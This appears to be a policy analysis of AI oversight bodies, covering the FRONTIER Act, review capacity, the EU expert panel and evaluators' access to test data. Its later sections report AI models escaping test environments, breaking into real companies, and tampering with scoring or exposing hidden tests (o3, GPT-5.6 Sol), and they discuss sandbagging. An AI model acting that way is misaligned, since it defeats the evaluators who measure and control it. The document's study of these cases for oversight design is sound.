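An advisory body should have only as much power over releases as its evidence supports. It can correct an embarrassing mistake in a public finding the next day, but a mistaken block deprives everyone of a useful product and may let a competitor take the market. Current test results depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's capabilities, and they seldom have agreed margins of error. The case for letting a new body require a response and a short delay is therefore stronger than the case for giving it a veto. An official accountable to elected politicians and the courts could hold the power to block releases and use it on the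 body's advice.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to that arrangement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations into three tiers. It defines the upper two by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

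| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

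Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. The bill would let the government raise the size and computing limits by regulation, but not lower them. That seems backwards for the computing limit, since better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

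According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations. Each very large developer would retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release.

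The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Mitigation is "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of both. Verifiers would need a measure of benefit that doesn't yet exist for AI. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same evaluation record because one expected the model to speed up medical research and the other didn't.

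Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard. It would keep the licence only if it had identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections and could show that the developer had failed to make them. Applicants for a licence must propose a procedure for prescribing corrections, and the Under Secretary's rules would set out when corrections become compulsory. Depending on those rules, verifiers might gain the power to attach conditions.

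Sexton objects that no verifier or official has to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Continuing assessment makes this less serious, because the verifier could warn of problems during training. But a model could still reach the public without anyone outside the company having formed a view on it.

The bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking verifiers' licences. The summary from Trahan's office includes no such panel for the harder decision of whether to suspend a model. A permanent review body could fill that gap by examining the verifier's referral, giving the Secretary written advice within days and publishing as much of that advice as security allowed.

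The bill's rules for emergency orders answer most of the complaints about the Fable 5 suspension.

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | Emergency order under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A reported jailbreak; no published criterion | An imminent catastrophic risk; a final order needs a written finding |
| Time limit | None published | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
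| Way out | Negotiation | Conditions stated in the order |
| Appeal | None defined | Fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal court |
| Report | No explanation when it ended | Congress receives every order |

Even so, the government could probably have suspended Fable 5 under these rules. The shutdown lasted 19 days, well within the 45 allowed for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. "Imminent" is also broader in the bill than in ordinary speech. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk that exists now counts even if the disaster itself is not close. The main gain from the rules would have been a stated reason that Anthropic could challenge in court.

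The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who preferred the June method could still try to avoid the time limits by describing the problem as an export-control matter. Congress could prevent this by applying the same procedure to any federal order that takes a frontier model off the market.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, the bill was still with two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte,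 who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's rewrite would also let stronger state laws stand, whereas the July text barred states from placing new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. She outlined the change on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change would reduce a danger Khan raised about OpenAI's blueprint, which was that Congress might override working state laws years before the federal replacement was ready. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes overriding the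 states, would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

California's SB 813 would also use private verifiers, but it would reward certification instead of requiring it. As State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, the attorney general would license private organisations to certify developers' models. A developer sued over injury or damage caused by a certified model could use the certificate in its defence. A developer that was refused a certificate could still release its model. The scheme would appeal mainly to developers who feared lawsuits, and they would have every reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Londoño asks whether, under the White House framework, a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable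 after the government had approved its model. Any legislature needs to answer the same question before it attaches legal protection to a certificate.

### How many reviews at once

The power to delay a release means little if the reviewers can't finish in time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need a review, and each review takes 30 days. Those 30 reviews would take 900 days in total, so about 2.5 would be under way on an average day. Three teams, each reviewing one model at a time, would seem to be enough.

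They would often fall short, because releases don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and the law also sets a deadline of 30 days. A team then has to start on the day the model arrives, and a model that finds all three teams busy will miss its review. Telephone engineers worked out long ago how often a caller finds every line engaged, and the same formula applies here. If a is the average number of reviews that would be under way with unlimited teams, the share of models that find three teams busy is

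(a³/6) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6).

For a = 2.47, this comes to 2.50 ÷ 9.01, or 28%. In the next table, both assumptions vary and the deadline always equals the length of the review.

| Releases a year | Days per review | Average under way with unlimited teams | Share that three teams would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 30 | 15 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 30 | 30 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 30 | 60 | 4.9 | 52% |
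| 60 | 30 | 4.9 | 52% |
| 60 | 60 | 9.9 | 73% |

Under OpenAI's deadline rule, about eight of the 30 models in the original example would go on sale without a finished review. The number might be higher, since developers often time their launches to compete. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also wait until its rivals had filled the queue.

With 30 releases a year, a fourth team would cut the share missed to 15%, and a fifth to 7%. If a team has ten people who each cost $400,000 a year including overheads, five teams cost $20 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget, and it would use up everything the AI Security and Innovation Act authorises. It is a fifth of the $100 million a year that Sexton recommends for CAISI. Money alone may not be enough. Khan expects scarce experts to be a tighter limit than computing power, and the Act would let the centre hire only 15 people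 under its special pay rules.

A body under pressure might shorten its reviews to meet every deadline. With 60 releases a year, three teams working without a break could give each model 18 days, and with 120 releases, nine. If a competent review takes at least 20 days, every review would be on time but inadequate. The public would find this harder to notice than a missed deadline, so the body should publish how many days of work went into each review.

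Reducing the number of full reviews helps more than hiring a fourth team. If half of the 30 releases were minor updates that needed only a quick check, three teams would miss 9% of the rest. Setting the deadline somewhat longer than a review takes also helps, because the review can then start a few days late if no team is free.

If time runs out without a decision, De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model, since otherwise officials could block it just by doing nothing. Khan fears that an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. Both worries are reasonable, and a single extension of fixed length would mostly address both. The body could use it only if early results suggested that the model crossed a threshold, and it would have to give its reasons in writing. After the extension, the developer could release the model unless the official with the power to block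 it had issued an order open to appeal. The 30 days should start only when the reviewers have everything they asked for, or a developer could use them up by answering questions slowly.

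## Choosing members and protecting their independence

The European Union's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts is probably the closest existing example of such a review body. Its 60 members can formally warn a regulator about a particular AI model, and the rules for choosing, paying and removing them are public. Anyone appointing a similar group can learn from those rules, including where they fail to protect members.

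### How the EU chose 60 experts

*Article 68* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up the panel. Its members advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, on how to test those models and which of them pose a systemic risk (roughly, a danger to the EU as a whole). They also help national authorities on request. They may not take instructions from anyone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

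The Commission took almost a year to recruit the panel. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an online overview, it opened applications on 16 June 2025, closed them on 14 September and announced the members on 1 June 2026. It also has to keep a reserve list of candidates who qualified but were not appointed, so it can replace a member without repeating the recruitment process.

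The panel must include at least one citizen of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which follow EU market rules. The Commission may leave a country out if nobody suitable applies or if including one of its citizens would leave the panel without an important field of expertise. If no country is left out, one member from each fills half of the panel's 60 seats. No country may have more than three members. Citizens of those 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which leaves at most 12 for people from the rest of the world.

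The European Commission's published list includes citizens of all 27 EU countries. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. Eleven members are from elsewhere, one short of the maximum, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* reports that only one of the three Italians lives and works in Italy, while the others are at Oxford and Cambridge. The nationality rule is easier to meet than it looks because it is based on citizenship rather than workplace, so a small country can be represented by a specialist who left it years ago.

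During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one if this could affect their independence. They must declare anything that could reasonably look like a conflict, including the interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Act defines "provider" broadly, as anyone who develops an AI system and offers it under their own name, even free of charge, so a university that publishes a chatbot could count. But the ban does not mention shares, past jobs, or contracts between a developer and the member's employer, which leaves those to the declarations and the Commission's judgement.

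These rules protect the panel from developers better than they protect it from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house science service provide the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they receive no pay for warnings they prepare on their own initiative.

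### A qualified alert, step by step

The formal warning is called a qualified alert. Members can start one at any time without an invitation from the Commission or the developer, a power that the FDA's committees lack. It works as follows:

1. Members identify a ground. *Article 90* of the Act allows an alert if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
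2. They gather evidence. They can use what they find themselves, or ask the Commission to request documents from the developer. Such a request needs a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, and the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 members. The AI Office has two weeks to accept or refuse it.
3. They write the alert, which must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the reasons for concern.
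4. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so 31 of the 60.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. It can demand information, evaluate the model, or require the developer to take measures. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit.
6. If the AI Office acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise it on the measures.

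The two-week limit is short enough to be useful when developers release models a month apart. But it starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before then. The panel's own work has no time limit, so gathering the evidence and securing 31 votes will probably take the longest.

Because an alert needs a majority of all members, a member who stands aside over a tie to the developer does as much to stop it as one who votes against it. If 15 members stood aside or missed the vote, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69%. The panel's rules of procedure must provide for a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection by a deadline usually count as agreeing. That could help with absences, but it would be strange to count a member with a conflict as agreeing. A better rule would require a majority of the members eligible to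 vote and a minimum number of votes.

Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the documents that the Commission obtains for them. If an alert is based on those documents, the other 57 members have to rely on a summary from these three. Restricting access protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but it gives a great deal of influence to three members appointed by the Commission. The panel could reduce this problem by letting a few members who doubt the alert read the same documents before the vote.

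The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to do so when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but this rule does not explicitly mention alerts. An alert could therefore fail without the public learning that it existed. Anyone copying the procedure should require the regulator to publish each alert's date, general subject and outcome.

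### What the panel cannot do

The panel can't approve or refuse a release, order a developer to wait, impose a fine, or make the AI Office act on an alert. EU law doesn't require developers to show the panel a new model before launch, and it doesn't require the AI Office to ask for the panel's opinion. OpenAI, for example, did not need the panel's advice before it released GPT-6 Astra.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The experts can only advise on the use of these powers, and the Commission needs enough technical staff to understand their advice. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that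 the unit overseeing the most advanced models has 37 officials and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

This shortage could lead the Commission to use panel members as testers, since it can appoint them to evaluate models on its behalf. If it does, it must consider whether the appointment affects the member's impartiality in any current panel task and, if so, reassign the task. This rule is sensible, but it could also prevent members from later voting on an alert that relies on their own tests.

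The panel has little public record so far. The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November, mentions one special meeting, held on 9 October, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its topics were incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. On the day of the meeting, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

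The page mentions no qualified alert. Since the secretariat may not have to publish alerts, this is only weak evidence that members haven't issued one. Five months is also too short to judge a new panel, especially since the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years. If so, the panel will have to become more active soon to have much influence on enforcement.

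### Three panels that write reports

Other international panels summarise research and do not review individual models. They are still useful examples when deciding who should appoint experts and who should control what those experts write.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compared it to the UN's climate panel. The UN Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses.

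The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The British government chose Bengio as chair, and he works with a team of writers and more than 100 contributing experts. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

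The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its scientists write long assessments of climate research and a short summary for governments.

| | EU Scientific Panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Commission | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | A bureau elected by governments, mainly from nominations |
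| Who can alter the text | The members | The members | The chair and writers, after comments | Governments and authors together, for the summary |
| Who pays | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | The UN, largely from existing resources | Britain pays for the secretariat | Governments, by voluntary contributions; authors are unpaid |
| How it records disagreement | By majority vote, with no duty to publish dissent | Left to the panel | The report describes where experts differ | The report describes scientific disputes; meeting records can note government objections |

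In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that AI governance was outside the UN's competence, that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and that the UN had not been transparent enough in choosing the members. Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel fully independent. Its defenders can point out that members serve in a personal capacity and that governments do not approve their report.

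The American objection to the UN's role is about who should govern AI, so it would apply even to a perfectly independent panel. It also fits a wider policy. Transformer quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger. The Secretary-General's office chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and governments voted on the list as a whole, so an outsider can't easily tell why one candidate succeeded and another failed. Publishing the selectors' scores for successful candidates would have answered this complaint with fairly little effort.

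Independence from companies deserves at least as much attention. The founding resolution excludes UN employees and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not exclude people who work for AI developers. Including them is easier to justify on a panel that summarises published research than on one that would judge their employers' unreleased models.

### Why the climate panel needs governments' approval

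Government delegates must agree by consensus on every line of the IPCC's summary. They meet for about a week, often through the night, while the authors check that each change is consistent with the underlying science. The authors can refuse a false sentence, but a single determined government can usually get a sentence it finds awkward removed. Governments do not edit the long chapters line by line.

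The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, said in 2014 that governments had cut most of his section of the summary because its wording might have affected their negotiating positions. He described the remaining text as accurate but uninformative, and suggested that the document might be better called a summary by policymakers than a summary for them. Other authors objected when governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income.

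In return, governments find it hard to disown conclusions that their own delegates approved. This has been valuable in climate negotiations, where nearly 200 countries need a common account of the facts before they can argue about who should cut emissions. The International AI Safety Report instead gives its chair and writers the final say. Its first edition could therefore state that some experts found a loss of control over AI implausible while others thought it likely. A text that governments had to agree on might have blurred or omitted that disagreement.

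Line-by-line government approval would be a poor choice for advice on a particular model. The governments that host the leading developers could remove any finding that hurt those companies, and a week of negotiation would take up nearly a quarter of a 30-day review. Governments could instead approve the body's general methods every year or two, when no model is waiting for review. This would give them some reason to accept its findings even though they could not edit them.

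### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In a letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a new international body. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. By 19 October, the letter had 499 signatures (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft it, said the drafters were concerned about models breaking out of their test environments (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

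dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that build, test or run models capable of cyberattacks should at first keep them disconnected from the internet by default. An international body should develop standards for giving such models safe access to outside networks, and should keep a record of containment failures. Finally, organisations should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

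The recent incidents are a good argument for keeping the record. InfoCom reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. Two of the companies learned of it from Anthropic, so they depended on a developer being willing to check its own logs and tell them. In another case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a test environment based on UK AISI's framework and copied answers from the internet. Other organisations that use the framework would want to know how the model did this.

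The proposed body would set standards and keep a registry of incidents. It would not decide on releases, and Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter gives it no legal power over companies. Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compares the body's work to that of aviation investigators, who study crashes so that the whole industry can learn from them. He adds that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same regulations. This seems achievable, because a government can share an incident report without giving up control over its own companies.

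Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger international body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports. He discussed the idea with other G7 ministers in September, according to Arab48, but it remains a proposal.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. CNA reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and aren't evidence of an existential threat, but doesn't give this as his reason for not signing. This view is compatible with most of what the letter asks for. Someone who thinks that engineers built bad test environments has good reason to want better standards for them, and InfoCom reports that the signatories also blame poor cybersecurity practice. A sceptic could still object to creating an international institution for a problem that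 companies might fix themselves. The letter's recommendations leave open who would appoint the body's members, who would pay for it, and whether developers' employees could serve.

### Expertise and ties to developers

Most experts in testing advanced models have ties to developers, including several members of the EU panel. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen have worked at METR. These ties don't show that the members are biased, and a former employee may well be harder on a company than an outsider would be. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties would have trouble noticing when a developer had tested its model badly.

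A designer can treat these ties differently according to their strength. People who currently work for a developer or own shares in one should not be members. A former employee could serve but take no part in reviews of that employer for a fixed time, perhaps two years. A tester's staff could explain their results to the panel but not vote on whether those results were good enough. The difficult case is a member whose organisation depends on a developer for access to its next model. The EU's published declarations could reveal such arrangements, provided members think to list them.

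If members' ties distort their advice, the effect should appear in their voting record. Researchers were able to link financial ties to votes on the FDA's committees because the votes were public and numerous. An AI body should likewise publish each member's vote and reasons after a delay, with dangerous details removed. It will review far fewer products than the FDA, so a clear pattern may take many years to emerge. In the meantime, outsiders could watch for other signs, such as reviewers softening their conclusions shortly before joining a developer.

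A panel with too little expertise would repeat the developer's summary in its opinions, seldom ask for another experiment, and miss flaws that outside testers kept finding. Excluding everyone with industry experience after a conflict-of-interest scandal would probably make these problems more common.

### National balance and technical depth

The EU lists eight main areas of expertise on its panel, including cyber offence, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power. If each of the 60 members specialised in one area, each area would have seven or eight specialists. An alert about a cyber capability would then need votes from at least 23 members in other fields, even if every cyber specialist supported it. Adding members for national balance may therefore make the panel slower to persuade without improving its expertise in the subject of the alert.

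National balance is still useful. A warning from a panel with members from 27 EU countries is harder to dismiss as one government's industrial policy. Members from smaller countries may notice that a developer tested a model's safeguards only in English, or that a proposed safeguard depends on an agency their country does not have. The EU keeps the whole panel broad and assigns each task to a rapporteur and two contributors with the right skills. An international body could do the same.

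The lists of rapporteurs would show whether this worked. If the same five people led every technical task for several years, most of the other members would be there for appearance. If governments without a member on the panel ignored its advice while others followed it, the designer would have given too little weight to balance. Outsiders could see neither pattern unless the body published who worked on each task.

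### Fixed terms, renewal and removal

Members of the EU panel are better protected against dismissal than members of the American vaccine committee were. The regulation allows the Commission to end a member's term if the member resigns or breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but gives it no general power to remove someone for unwelcome advice. A hostile official could still misuse the conflict-of-interest rules, but would need separate grounds for removing each member.

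The rules protect independence less well at renewal. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed, but the regulation sets no criteria for reappointment. All 60 terms should end together around June 2028. The Commission could then replace the entire panel without dismissing anyone, or shrink it, since it sets the number of members for each term. A member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid embarrassing the Commission in the months before the first one ends.

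Longer, staggered terms would help. Suppose the 60 members served for six years without renewal, and 20 of them left every two years. A new Commission that wanted a compliant panel could choose only 20 members at first and would have to wait another two years to choose a majority. However, some members' technical knowledge would become outdated over six years. Four-year terms, with half the panel leaving every two years, would be a reasonable compromise, and temporary specialists could supply the newest skills.

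Pay needs similar protection. The Commission could set aside a fixed number of paid days for members to spend on alerts of their own, without asking the AI Office first. A total of 300 days a year would give each member five. That is a small amount, but it would be enough for a few members to investigate a suspicion properly before asking the other 50 or so to vote on it.

Signs of political pressure on members would include several of them leaving after unwelcome advice, or the panel's advice changing soon after its membership did, without new evidence. Pressure through money and renewal would be harder to notice. The panel would answer every request from the AI Office but never issue an alert of its own, even after outsiders had reported serious incidents. A lack of alerts could also mean that the models were safe, so the panel should publish how many suspicions its members investigated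 and, in general terms, why they dropped them.

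## Obtaining developers' test data

Even an expert, independent review body can judge only the evidence it receives, and the developer holds nearly all the relevant evidence. The body's founders have to decide what to ask for and what happens when a developer refuses.

### What an evaluation record should contain

The evaluation record is everything that documents a test. Developers usually publish only a summary of it, in a document called a system card or model report. A reviewer needs much more:

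| Item | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Final model version | Whether the developer tested the model it plans to release |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Transcripts of the runs | How the model succeeded or failed, and whether the score is right |
| Reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working on a problem | Whether the model noticed the test, cheated or held back |
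| Elicitation settings | Whether better prompts, tools or more computation would have raised the score |
| Failed and discarded runs | Whether the developer left out results that would change the answer |
| Human comparison data | Whether "better than experts" refers to real experts with enough time |
| Safeguard tests | How much skill and effort it takes to get past the protections |
| Draft conclusion | Whether the evidence supports the decision, and who disagreed |

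Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 45 of 50 hacking tasks and completes four of the other five. Its score is 8%, but it completed 80% of the tasks it attempted. An attacker with a jailbreak might succeed at close to 80% of the tasks, or at fewer if the safeguards let through only the easy ones. The reviewer can't tell which without a test of the model with its safeguards off.

The draft conclusion is easy to overlook because it isn't a test result. A reviewer who sees it early can ask for a missing experiment while the developer still has time to run it. The draft may also record doubts that are left out of the published version.

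The shallowest access to the model itself lets outsiders send it prompts through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. Deeper access adds versions without safeguards, reasoning traces and permission to retrain the model. The deepest access includes the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and the calculations inside the model as it runs.

A tester may need all of this to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, but a reviewer mostly needs the complete record and the right to have a tester repeat any doubtful test. A review body could therefore do most of its work without holding a model's weights.

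### METR's test of o3 in 2025

Missing information limited what METR could conclude in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published in April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR evaluated earlier checkpoints (versions saved before training was complete) over 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret them.

METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, succeeding half the time. It also detected cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21%), for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken those runs for excellent engineering, and the overall rate of 1% would not have revealed the problem with that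 task.

METR could not determine whether o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. It saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but the signs might have appeared only in the model's reasoning. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission to the European Commission from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, quotes METR's warning that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also said it had limited access to information that mattered for interpreting the results.

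METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But its evidence could support only the conclusion that the model looked safe enough if it had done its best on the tests. A review body that advised on o3 from the same evidence would have had to include the same condition.

### What METR received in 2026

OpenAI has since given METR much more. For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and judged strategic underperformance unlikely, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. METR (2026) then evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with the following access:

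| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Earlier checkpoints | Final checkpoint |
| Version with fewer protections | None reported | A "railfree" version |
| Reasoning | METR worked from outputs | Raw reasoning traces |
| OpenAI's own information | Some internal results, with context | Benchmark scores, answers on key safety claims, internal incidents |
| Help with elicitation | None reported | A setup guide for OpenAI's coding software |

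Better access did not produce a clean measurement, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, for example. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
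|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. All three come from the same runs, so a developer could make the model look ordinary or extraordinary by reporting only one of them and not saying how it handled the cheating. The record therefore has to include discarded runs and the rule for discarding them.

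METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR calls the access it received an excellent step forward, but its conclusion depended partly on trusting what OpenAI reported.

METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for secrets, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

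Deeper access can make a reviewer less free to speak. Unless the agreement protects the right to publish, the developer can suppress the parts of a conclusion that depend on confidential traces and incident reports.

### Voluntary access and the host government

METR's evaluations, like those of CAISI and UK AISI, depend on voluntary agreements. Developers like this arrangement because they choose when to be evaluated. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their findings or supplement their expertise. Voluntary access is quick to arrange, but developers can end it without explanation, and a government can also interrupt it, as UK AISI learned in 2026.

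Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

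Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but the British government played down its importance.

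The American reason is serious, since a model that finds security flaws could find them in federal computers. The request was only that the American tests come first, but if those tests take 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, the foreign tester sees it no earlier than customers do. The two governments could have avoided this by testing at the same time.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said he was "very confident" about the latest generation. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

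UK AISI is the best-funded government tester in the world, but its money and skill did not protect its access. A review body outside the United States could lose access just as easily. It could reduce that risk by having reviewers in several countries and by getting written consent from the host government as well as the developer. It could also say publicly which models it had not seen, as de Zoete did in his letter. Without that letter, outsiders might have assumed that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 as it had tested the model's predecessors.

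### What the Paris call promises

The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced on 9 November 2026, is a newer set of voluntary promises. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did ten companies and four non-profit organisations. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Microsoft, Hugging Face and Japan's Sakana AI among the companies.

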